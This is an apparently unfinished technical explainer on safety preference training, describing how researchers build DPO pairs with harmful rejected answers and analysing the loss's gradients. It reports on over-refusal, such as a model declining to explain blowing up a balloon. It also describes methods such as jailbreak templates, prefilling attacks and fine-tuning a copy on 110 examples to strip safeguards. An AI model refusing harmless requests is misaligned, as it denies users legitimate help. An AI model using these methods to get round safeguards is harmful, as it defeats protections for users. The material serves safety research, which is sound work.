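# Adversarially generated harmful responses as rejected examples in safety preference training

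## What is a preference pair with a harmful rejected answer?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers show the model two answers to the same prompt and adjust it to favour one, the chosen response, over the other, the rejected response. Unlike an example to imitate, the pair also shows the model what to avoid, which in safety training is often a harmful answer. A model with some safety training mostly declines to write harmful answers, so developers may have to attack it to get one.

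Suppose a user asks for help planning a bank robbery. The chosen response is a refusal, perhaps with a sentence explaining why, and the rejected response is a workable plan. Training on this pair should make the refusal more likely and the plan less likely in reply to that request. The pair consists of two texts and a ranking, with no rule about robbery or explanation of what was wrong with the plan, so the model has to learn any general lesson from many such pairs.

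Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built Egida, a dataset of such pairs, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and described it in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public sources and rewrote them in 20 attack styles. They then gave the training portion to four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, they kept that answer as the rejected response and paired it with a safe reply from an unrelated model. Each model had its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 unsafe answers, so the target model itself had generated every rejected response.

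### Where such pairs came from

The practice goes back to the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and provoke harmful replies, which is known as red-teaming. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. For training, the researchers treated the other reply as the better one. The first batch had 42,000 of these comparisons, alongside 44,000 that ranked replies for helpfulness.

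Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the collection in more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 attacks. Showing workers two replies gave them twice as many chances to get a harmful one, and it produced ready-made preference pairs. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the 324 workers. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the first large harmlessness dataset reflects the ideas of relatively few people about what harm looks like.

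Unlike in the robbery example, the preferred reply in these early pairs was not necessarily good, only less harmful than the other. Because workers always steered towards the worse reply, the model rarely saw a skilled answer deep into a hostile conversation. Bai and colleagues concluded that the data taught their models only what to avoid. Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness, where a flat refusal scores well and is easy to learn.

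A group at Peking University then built larger public sets for *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They took the opening questions of red-team conversations, mostly Anthropic's, and sampled several answers to each from Alpaca-7B, a small open model with weak safety behaviour. Crowdworkers labelled every question and answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both very helpful and very harmful. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons for each ranking, and about 55% of its safety labels are "unsafe". A harmless answer always ranks above a harmful one in this release, which brings the pairs closer to the robbery example.

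Its successor, released in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew prompts from it, and *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) trained eight model families on it.

### The DPO loss

Anthropic's method needed two steps after collecting comparisons: train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function on the pairs could replace both. Most of the work on harmful rejected answers uses this loss or a relative of it:

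$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the target model with its current weights $\theta$, which training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

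The loss subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen response's, with both scaled by $\beta$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a higher probability gives a smaller loss.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the robbery plan by 15, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The term inside the sigmoid is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same shift would reduce the loss only to about 0.60, and the model would have to move ten times as far from its starting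 point to reach 0.13. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model. When Cherednichenko and Klypa tried 0.01 on Llama 3.1, the quality of the answers collapsed. They cite earlier work that found the best results near 0.1 and worse ones at 1 and above.

The formula comes from the older two-step method. That method maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The policy that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

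$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that nobody can compute cheaply. Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons in which the chance of preferring one answer is the sigmoid of the difference in reward. Since $Z$ depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, it drops out of the difference. What remains is the DPO loss.

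That derivation doesn't refer to harm. The loss has the same form for a pair about robbery as for a pair about tone, and it starts at 0.69 for every pair, even when the model was already nearly certain to refuse. The first dialogue experiment used about 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues from Anthropic, but Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers for helpfulness and did not test whether the model had become harder to attack.

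### The attack and the answer it draws out

In this field, "adversarial" can describe either a prompt or a response. An adversarial prompt is an input designed to attack the model. It is usually a jailbreak, which gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks into those that people write by hand, those that another language model writes, and those that an optimisation procedure finds by search. An adversarially obtained response is the model's harmful output under such an attack.

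Jailbreak prompts and harmful answers don't have to occur together. A developer can train a model to refuse a list of jailbreaks without collecting a harmful answer to any of them. The unsafe answers in *BeaverTails* came from a weakly safeguarded model replying to provocative questions that were not elaborately disguised.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for a seed request, an attack query that rewrites the seed while preserving its intent, and a response to the attack query. In the robbery case, the seed openly asks for a plan, the attack query might present the same request as research for a novel, and the response is the plan.

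Whoever builds the pair must also choose which prompt to use as $x$. The Egida pairs keep the attacked prompt, so the model trains on the same input that got it to respond harmfully. But if every prompt in the data that disguises its request is paired with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever it detects a disguise, whatever the request is. It would then also refuse a novelist's harmless question if the wording resembled a disguise.

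The alternative is to attach the harmful answer to the plain request. This removes the disguise as a cue, but the model then gets no training in recognizing disguised requests, so any protection against jailbreaks has to generalize from plain ones. The answer is also likely to fit the plain request poorly. For example, an answer elicited by a fictional framing may be written as fiction, which makes it an odd reply to a direct question and one the model would be very unlikely to give.

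Paulus and colleagues use both the attacked prompt and the original seed request. Their loss takes the attacked prompt as $x$, while the judge that picks the winning response compares the two responses against the seed. This seems sensible, because a judge that saw only the disguised wording might be misled by it too. They also start from harmless seeds as well as harmful ones. For a harmless seed, the more compliant answer wins even when the attacker has rewritten the request to look suspicious, so a disguise no longer predicts a refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that developers should avoid mixing safe data with the unsafe samples.

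### How researchers measure the result

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. It depends on the prompts and on the judge, the model or person that decides which answers count as harmful.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta that labels each answer safe or unsafe, and averaged the results over attack styles. They kept the styles and topics in the test set out of training. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 100 answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. An answer that scored 4 would count as a failure, though Llama Guard might well have labelled it unsafe. With only 100 samples, a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Cherednichenko and Klypa report ASR on four standard collections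 of harmful prompts but leave testing against jailbreaks to future work, so a low ASR in their study mostly shows that a model refuses openly harmful requests.

Judges also make mistakes, or at least disagree with people. In a study by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, five of the researchers labelled answers to 1,000 requests, with three raters for each. Leaving out the cases that raters marked as uncertain, Llama Guard agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time, and the raters agreed among themselves 75.48% of the time. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since one compares a rater with the classifier and the other compares three raters with each other. They do suggest that the classifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, though they still disagree on more than one answer in five. I would not read much into a gap of a few points between two papers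 that use different judges.

Ranking answers by harm is harder than labeling them safe or unsafe. In the larger *BeaverTails* release, crowdworkers agreed on the label 81.68% of the time but on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time. Pairing a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer avoids most of this disagreement, which is one practical reason to use such pairs.

A more basic weakness of ASR is that a model that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible score. Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model can be harmless simply by declining to help. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. A model that produces nonsense can also get a low ASR, which is why Cherednichenko and Klypa treated the ASR of their collapsed model as uninformative.

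*XSTest* (2023) is a test suite of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. In its experiments, one version of Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question meaningless. The paper attributes such failures to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with a main set of about 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic and a harder subset of about 1,000. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran both sets and detected refusals by matching keywords, which takes little compute but can miss a refusal in unusual wording.

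Both benchmarks test how a model responds to alarming words, but they don't include harmless requests wrapped in jailbreaks. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak could therefore pass both easily.

That gap affects how to interpret any fall in ASR after training on harmful rejected answers. The model may have learned to recognise harmful requests under unfamiliar disguises, in which case ASR should fall on new attack styles while harmless requests, including disguised ones, still get answers. Or it may have learned something simpler, such as giving a stock apology whenever a prompt looks odd or contains a worrying word. Cherednichenko and Klypa's results give some reason to suspect the simpler explanation, since DPO sharply reduced ASR across their models but also raised over-refusal. However, their pairs came from an ordinary preference dataset, so the results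 don't show whether pairs built from a model's own failures under attack teach it to recognise harm or only to refuse more.

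## How are the harmful answers obtained?

A model that already refuses most dangerous requests rarely gives harmful answers, so a developer who wants to build preference pairs from its own failures has to induce them. Researchers attack the target model, fine-tune a copy of it to comply, use another model with weaker safeguards, steer generation towards toxic text, or reuse transcripts in which people provoked a model into harmful answers. These methods differ in how many pairs they yield, whether the answers are really harmful, and whether the target model would plausibly have written them itself.

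### Attacking the target model

The most direct method, used to produce the Egida pairs, is to rewrite dangerous requests in many attack styles, send them to the target model and keep the answers that a judge labels unsafe. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues produced 61,830 prompts this way, including the unaltered requests. Most of their attack styles are fixed templates that, for example, wrap a request in fiction or present it as code. For two styles, another language model rewrote the requests.

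To get the chosen responses, the researchers sent the plain requests to Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small with an instruction to answer as harmlessly as possible. Phi mostly gave one-line refusals. Mistral wrote fuller replies but was less safe, with an attack success rate of 21% on the plain requests, compared with 1% for Phi. The researchers therefore filtered the answers with Llama Guard and then reviewed them. An unsafe chosen response does direct damage because training makes the model more likely to produce it.

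Some developers skip the attack and use the worst of several ordinary answers as the rejected response. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Japanese model had a judge score candidate answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5, then used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. If the model answers a prompt safely every time, the lowest score may go to the clumsiest refusal, so the developers looked for pairs with large differences in score. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer a certain length. That filter probably removes many pairs of a short refusal and a long, detailed plan.

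The target model can certainly write the answers an attack obtains from it, at least in reply to the attacked prompt. But attacks produce fewer harmful answers as the model gets safer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that after training, even the most successful attack style worked only about 5% of the time, so a second round would need many more prompts to produce as many pairs. A developer can also train an attacker to look for new failures, as Paulus and colleagues did.

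### Fine-tuning a copy to comply

A small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, used this weakness to produce training data. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 110 examples from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, taking ten from each of its 11 categories. The copy then wrote the rejected responses to 220 requests from HEx-PHI and 180 from SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe instructions, while the original model wrote the chosen ones. The researchers reviewed all 400 pairs by hand and regenerated answers where necessary.

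The copy starts with the same weights as the target model, so it presumably has much the same knowledge. The target model would rarely start an answer the way the copy does, but it may well continue an answer that starts that way. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker starts the model's answer with compliant text. Before any of their safety training, Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer about 55% of the time. The target model therefore seems able to produce text like the copy's. One risk is that the copy picks up the tone and format of its few seed examples and repeats them in every answer.

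*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text and set out their reasoning as a series of simulated tool calls. The researchers generated 3,000 damaged versions of good reasoning traces, each with one of five types of error, such as leaving out a necessary tool call. They fine-tuned a model on these and used it to produce rejected traces for 18,654 pairs, about six times the seed data. However, a damaged trace may be careless rather than harmful.

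### Borrowing a model with weaker safeguards

A developer can also download a model that already complies with harmful requests. Some of these models have had little safety training, while others are "abliterated", meaning someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusal.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what changes inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it learns to refuse jailbreaks. Llama refused some of their requests for harmful answers, so they used Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B, a larger, weakly aligned model from the same family, and instructed it never to refuse. For the chosen responses, they instructed Llama-3.1-405B to refuse and explain why. The training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, some plain and some rewritten as attacks, and 1,300 harmless ones. For the harmless prompts, the helpful answer was instead the chosen response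 and a refusal was the rejected one.

This method works however well the target model resists attack, but neither answer in the pair comes from the target model. A model with nearly nine times as many parameters may produce information that the target can't, or write in a way that the target never would. Some attacks, such as one that reverses the characters of a request and another that hides it inside code, make the mismatch worse because the 8B model had trouble interpreting the prompts. Before training, these two attacks scored 0.000 and 0.079 for harmfulness, compared with 0.744 for the most effective attack. If Hermes did decode such a prompt and answer it, the pair would train the 8B model away from an answer it could hardly have given.

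A model instructed never to refuse can still fail to comply by misunderstanding the request or answering vaguely. Pan and colleagues do not mention checking for this when they describe how they built the pairs.

### Steering generation towards toxicity

In two papers from 2024, researchers made the target model write toxic text on demand. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, used a control token, a special marker in the prompt. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary conversations and on 8,000 conversations that ended in an unsafe reply, attaching the token to each of the 8,000. The model then gave a toxic reply when the token was added. For each conversation in the preference data, they sampled two ordinary replies and one toxic one. A larger chat model picked the better of the two ordinary replies, and the researchers dropped cases where it judged both good or both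 bad.

The toxic reply $y_t$ enters the loss through an added term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]+\gamma\,[h_{\text{tox}}(y_w)-h_{\text{tox}}(y_t)]\big)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary DPO comparison. In the second, $h_{\text{tox}}$ is also a log-ratio, but it compares the current model with a frozen copy with the control token switched on. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than this toxic copy to give the chosen reply and less likely to give the toxic one. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this second comparison counts.

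Kim and Lee hypothesized that a model learns more from toxic replies it might write than from ones it would never write. They did not test this directly, since they never used toxic replies from another source in preference training. Their model was less evasive but slightly more toxic than one trained with standard DPO from the same fine-tuned model. On 772 hostile test conversations, GPT-4 judged 33.9% of their model's replies evasive and 1.2% toxic, compared with 41.5% and 0.2% for the DPO model. These figures come from a single training run.

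The control token also had a drawback. Before preference training, the model that had learned from the unsafe conversations gave toxic replies 13.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% for a model that had not seen them. The training seems to have made the model more toxic even in ordinary use. Kim and Lee warn that users could trigger this toxicity by accident and that others could exploit it deliberately.

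Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, steered the much smaller GPT-2 medium from the inside. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activations. As the model generated text, a technique called PPLM used the classifier to shift those activations in the direction that made the output more toxic. The steered text follows the rule

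$$p(y\mid a)\propto p(y)\,p(a\mid y),$$

where $a$ is the property of being toxic. A continuation becomes likely if the model already finds it fairly probable and the classifier finds it toxic. Stronger steering gives the classifier more say, so the text drifts further from what the model would normally write.

One dataset of 24,576 pairs uses Wikipedia sentences as prompts, with the model's normal continuation as the chosen response and a continuation steered by a classifier as the rejected one. Any sentence can serve as a prompt, so the supply of pairs is almost unlimited. However, the words most closely aligned with the classifier are obscenities, so these pairs can teach a model to swear less but contain little of the practical help that makes a robbery plan dangerous.

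A more recent method uses repeated sampling instead of steering. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) starts with innocuous prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. For each prompt, it samples 25 responses from a base model and from a detoxified version of that model, then takes the rejected response from the base model. The two responses in a pair must differ by more than 0.3 on an automatic toxicity score.

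### Reusing human red-team transcripts

Anthropic's red-team conversations are the best-known dataset of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. Kim and Lee took their 8,000 unsafe conversations from a similar dataset, Bot Adversarial Dialogue (2021). Its crowdworkers chatted naturally with a model while trying to get harmful replies, then labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Their messages are more varied than prompts built from templates.

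The harmful replies, though, came from the model the workers were talking to, which may be years older than the target model. When Kim and Lee used Anthropic's conversations, they deleted the final replies and had their own model write new ones, which they say helped training converge. This keeps the human turns, which probably go out of date more slowly than the model's.

Using the target model's own answers as rejected examples may help, but it was not enough in a recent Brazilian project. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on small Portuguese-language models that complied with harmful requests. The first attempt used ready-made pairs from the harmful part of a text collection, with nothing written by the model, and it failed. An attempt with the model's own answers also failed. In one of the three attempts, the measured gap between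 chosen and rejected responses reached a perfect score, but the answers the model generated did not change at all.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | Would the target model write it? | Is it really harmful? | Yield from a model that is hard to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the target model | Yes, in reply to the attacked prompt | Depends on the judge | Low, and lower after each round |
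| Copy fine-tuned to comply | Plausibly, once it gets past the refusal | Usually, though it needs checking | Limited mainly by the supply of requests |
| Weakly aligned or abliterated model | Less likely, especially if the other model is much larger | Usually, if that model understood the request | Limited mainly by the supply of requests |
| Steered generation | Less likely as steering gets stronger | Often offensive, seldom dangerous | Almost unlimited |
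| Human red-team transcripts | Often not, since another model wrote them | Usually, since people labelled it | Fixed by the size of the collection |

No source does well on all three. The answers that most clearly belong to the target model become scarcer as the model becomes safer. For a model that is already hard to attack, a fine-tuned copy looks like the best compromise, although none of these studies compares all five sources on the same target model.

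A developer can measure how natural an answer is for the target model by computing its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) applies this measure to chosen responses. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model, and training on them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. Training on refusals that the model had written itself did not have these effects. The same measure would show which rejected responses are unnatural for the target model.

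### When the judge is wrong

Most of these methods rely on an automatic judge at some point, so the judge's accuracy matters. To compare Llama Guard with human raters, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues took 100 answers from each of ten models, all replying to prompts from their dataset. Raters could label an answer safe, unsafe or uncertain. An answer was unsafe if it directly answered a malicious question, contained harmful information or validated harmful intentions. An answer that addressed the question in a disarming or educational way counted as safe.

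With uncertain labels excluded, Llama Guard agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifier is reliable. But about 63% of the raters' remaining labels were "safe", so a classifier that labeled every answer safe would have agreed with them about 63% of the time, only about 14 percentage points less than Llama Guard.

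With the uncertain labels included, all three raters gave the same label to 726 of the 1,000 answers. In 151 cases, the raters split two to one between "safe" and "unsafe". Individual raters called between 29% and 41% of the answers they rated unsafe. Llama Guard matched the raters well on topics such as illegal weapons and cybercrime, and less well on misinformation. Some of the disagreement came from the requests themselves. For example, a rater could reasonably see no harm in answering a question about why vegetarianism is the only ethical diet.

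A judge's overall agreement rate also doesn't show how many of the rejected responses are mislabelled. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 30% of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the judge flags 2,700 of them correctly and 350 safe answers by mistake, so about 11% of the rejected responses are mislabelled. If the target model is safer and only 2% of its answers are unsafe, the judge flags 180 correctly and 490 by mistake. Nearly three quarters of the "harmful" answers are then acceptable, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. Attacking a more robust model therefore yields fewer pairs, and a larger share of them are mislabelled.

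Some mislabelled pairs push the model towards over-refusal. If the rejected response is a helpful reply to a harmless question and the chosen response is a refusal, the model learns to refuse harmless questions. If the rejected response is an educational reply to a harmful question, the model learns to prefer a flat refusal to explaining the danger. These errors don't show up in ASR, because refusing more also lowers it.

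If the rejected response is also a refusal, training can make a model more likely to comply with unsafe prompts. Training lowers the probability of the rejected refusal relative to the preferred one, but the two may share most of their wording, so this can make refusals in general less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts to which models had initially produced two refusals. After DPO training on data that included these prompts, the models complied with them.

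The DPO loss is computed the same way whether or not a pair is labelled correctly. If training on the correct pairs has made the model favour acceptable answers, a mislabelled pair will have a high loss, and DPO will weight it more heavily than pairs the model already ranks as labelled.

A judge model can also distort the data by refusing to score answers. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge refused to score two of the six safety questions in a benchmark, whatever answer it was given, and that their software had silently left these questions out of the results. If this happened during pair construction, the dataset would lose some of its most sensitive prompts without anyone noticing. Menezes and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the judge's instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

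Manual review is the most thorough remedy, and it was practical for the 400 pairs Zhao and colleagues used. For larger sets, developers can require a wide gap in scores between the two answers, as *Patching LLM Like Software* does, or drop cases where the judge's assessment shows no clear difference, as Kim and Lee did. Both approaches remove doubtful labels, but they also remove partly or mildly harmful responses, which may be the most useful ones for training. Testing the finished model with a different judge also helps, because a developer who uses one classifier both to choose the pairs and to measure ASR may train the model to score well on that classifier even where the classifier is wrong.

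### Storing and releasing harmful answers

A preference dataset with harmful rejected responses is also a collection of harmful requests with working answers. Anyone who has it can ignore the refusals and fine-tune a model on the rejected responses. Zhao and colleagues needed only 110 such examples to make a copy of a model comply with harmful requests, while the smallest of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' four preference datasets has 2,153. The fine-tuned copy is itself a hazard because it is a working model without safeguards.

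Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues released all their data, including the unsafe answers, so that others could reproduce and extend the work. Releasing unsafe answers may add little risk when they come from open models that anyone can download and attack. The risk would be larger for answers from a more capable model, or for answers that experts had corrected. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also released a separate set with only the prompts and safe responses. Other developers can run those prompts on their own models to collect new rejected responses, which avoids sharing harmful answers and produces pairs that fit the model they want to train.

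## What does the DPO loss do with a harmful rejected answer?

Each training pair slightly adjusts the target model's parameters, and the gradient of the DPO loss sets the direction and size of that adjustment. The gradient shows how most of what the model learns from a pair can come from the harmful answer, while the refusal becomes only slightly more likely, or even less likely.

### Both responses share one weight

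Let $m=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The reference model doesn't appear in the bracket because its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, but it still affects $m$. Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Both terms are multiplied by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which I will call the sigmoid weight.

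The sigmoid weight is 0.5 before the first update, when $m$ is zero, and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues considered this an advantage because training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. They found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a refusal by 2 nats (natural-log units), making it about 7.4 times as likely as before. Meanwhile, the log-probability of a 300-token harmful answer has fallen by 30 nats. The gap $m$ is then 32 nats, so $\beta m$ is 3.2 and the sigmoid weight is 0.039, about a thirteenth of its starting value. The model has almost stopped learning the refusal, even though the refusal accounts for only 2 of the 32 nats.

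Suppose instead that the refusal has lost 5 nats and the harmful answer has lost 37. The gap is still 32, so the loss is still 0.04 and the sigmoid weight is still 0.039. But the refusal is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. A developer who monitors only the loss, or only the gap, can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

The gap also measures change since the start of training, which can differ from what the model currently prefers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that some policies satisfy DPO's relative criterion while still ranking the two responses in the wrong order, and that the gradient weakens as a policy gets closer to reversing that order. This could easily happen with an attacked prompt, since the attack worked on the reference model. If the reference model gave the refusal a log-probability 40 nats below that of the harmful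 answer, a gap of 32 would still leave the refusal 8 nats below. The harmful answer would be about 3,000 times as likely as the refusal, but the sigmoid weight would already have fallen to 0.039.

A small sigmoid weight may slow training less than these numbers suggest. Zhao and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every pair saturates at about the same time, this scaling cancels much of the slowdown. It cancels less when the model also trains on another loss whose gradients don't shrink along with those from the pairs. In their experiments, such a loss, on ordinary instructions, made up 80% of the weighting.

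### Why long harmful answers make this worse

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large change in a long answer. A 300-token answer loses 30 nats if each token becomes about 10% less likely. For a 20-token refusal to gain 30 nats, each token would have to become about 4.5 times as likely, which is impossible for any token that already has a probability above 0.22.

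The refusal's log-probability also can't rise above zero. If the model gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole refusal starts at about −7 nats and can gain only about 7. The harmful answer's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly notes that training can keep reducing the loss by pushing the rejected response towards zero probability, whatever happens to the chosen one.

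An unlikely token's log-probability is also easier to change. A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The derivative is 0.1 for a refusal token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a harmful token with probability 0.01. A model with some safety training tends to give the opening of a harmful answer a low probability, so the same sigmoid weight produces a much larger gradient on the logits of that opening than on those of a refusal that is already likely.

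*SGDPO* (2025) describes the imbalance in terms of the ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of their logarithms. The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen ratio, divided by the derivative with respect to the rejected ratio, has magnitude

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}.$$

If the refusal has doubled in probability relative to the reference model and the harmful answer has halved, the DPO loss is a quarter as sensitive to the refusal's probability ratio as to the harmful answer's. This is consistent with a shared sigmoid weight, since the same change in a ratio changes its logarithm more when the ratio is small. But an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters and not these ratios directly, so the formula alone doesn't determine how fast each response's probability will change in practice.

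### The two faults in the gradient

Zhao and colleagues identify two faults in using DPO to teach refusal, and they designed a replacement loss, DOOR, to address both. To simplify the mathematics, they treat each complete answer as a single choice with its own logit.

The first fault is early saturation. Once the refusal's logit has risen by $C$ more than the harmful answer's, the sigmoid weight is at most about $e^{-\beta C}$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $C=32$, this bound is 0.041, close to the 0.039 in the example. The refusal then stops gaining much probability, even if the model still complies with some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues trained with $\beta=0.5$, where the sigmoid weight falls to 0.039 at a gap of 6.4 nats. At the more common setting of 0.1, the gap would have to be five times as large, so their results may make the fault look more serious than it usually is.

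The second fault is that the loss has no term for answers outside the pair. If training could move every answer's logit independently, one small update would change the log-probabilities in these proportions:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto 1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_o)\propto \pi(y_l)-\pi(y_w),$$

where $y_o$ is any other answer. The refusal would always become more likely. The other answers would become less likely if the model already preferred the refusal to the rejected answer, as it usually does for a plain request. On a successful attack prompt, the rejected answer may be more likely than the refusal, and then every answer outside the pair gains probability, including other harmful ones.

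In a real model, answers share parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others too. Zhao and colleagues point out that training the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely may also make some third answer more likely, which can take probability away from the refusal.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the interaction between the two responses gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, an ordinary gradient step changes them by

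$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is near zero, so the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If the inner product is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, both become less likely. If it is larger than $\|g_l\|^2$, both become more likely, including the harmful answer, even as the loss decreases.

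If the harmful answer's gradient $g_l$ is five times as long as the refusal's gradient $g_w$, the refusal's probability falls whenever the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.2. A long or unlikely harmful answer tends to have a large gradient, so it can lower the refusal's probability even when the two texts have little in common. The sigmoid weight multiplies both changes equally, so it affects how fast the probabilities move but not whether the refusal's probability rises or falls.

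### Changes at the start of the answer

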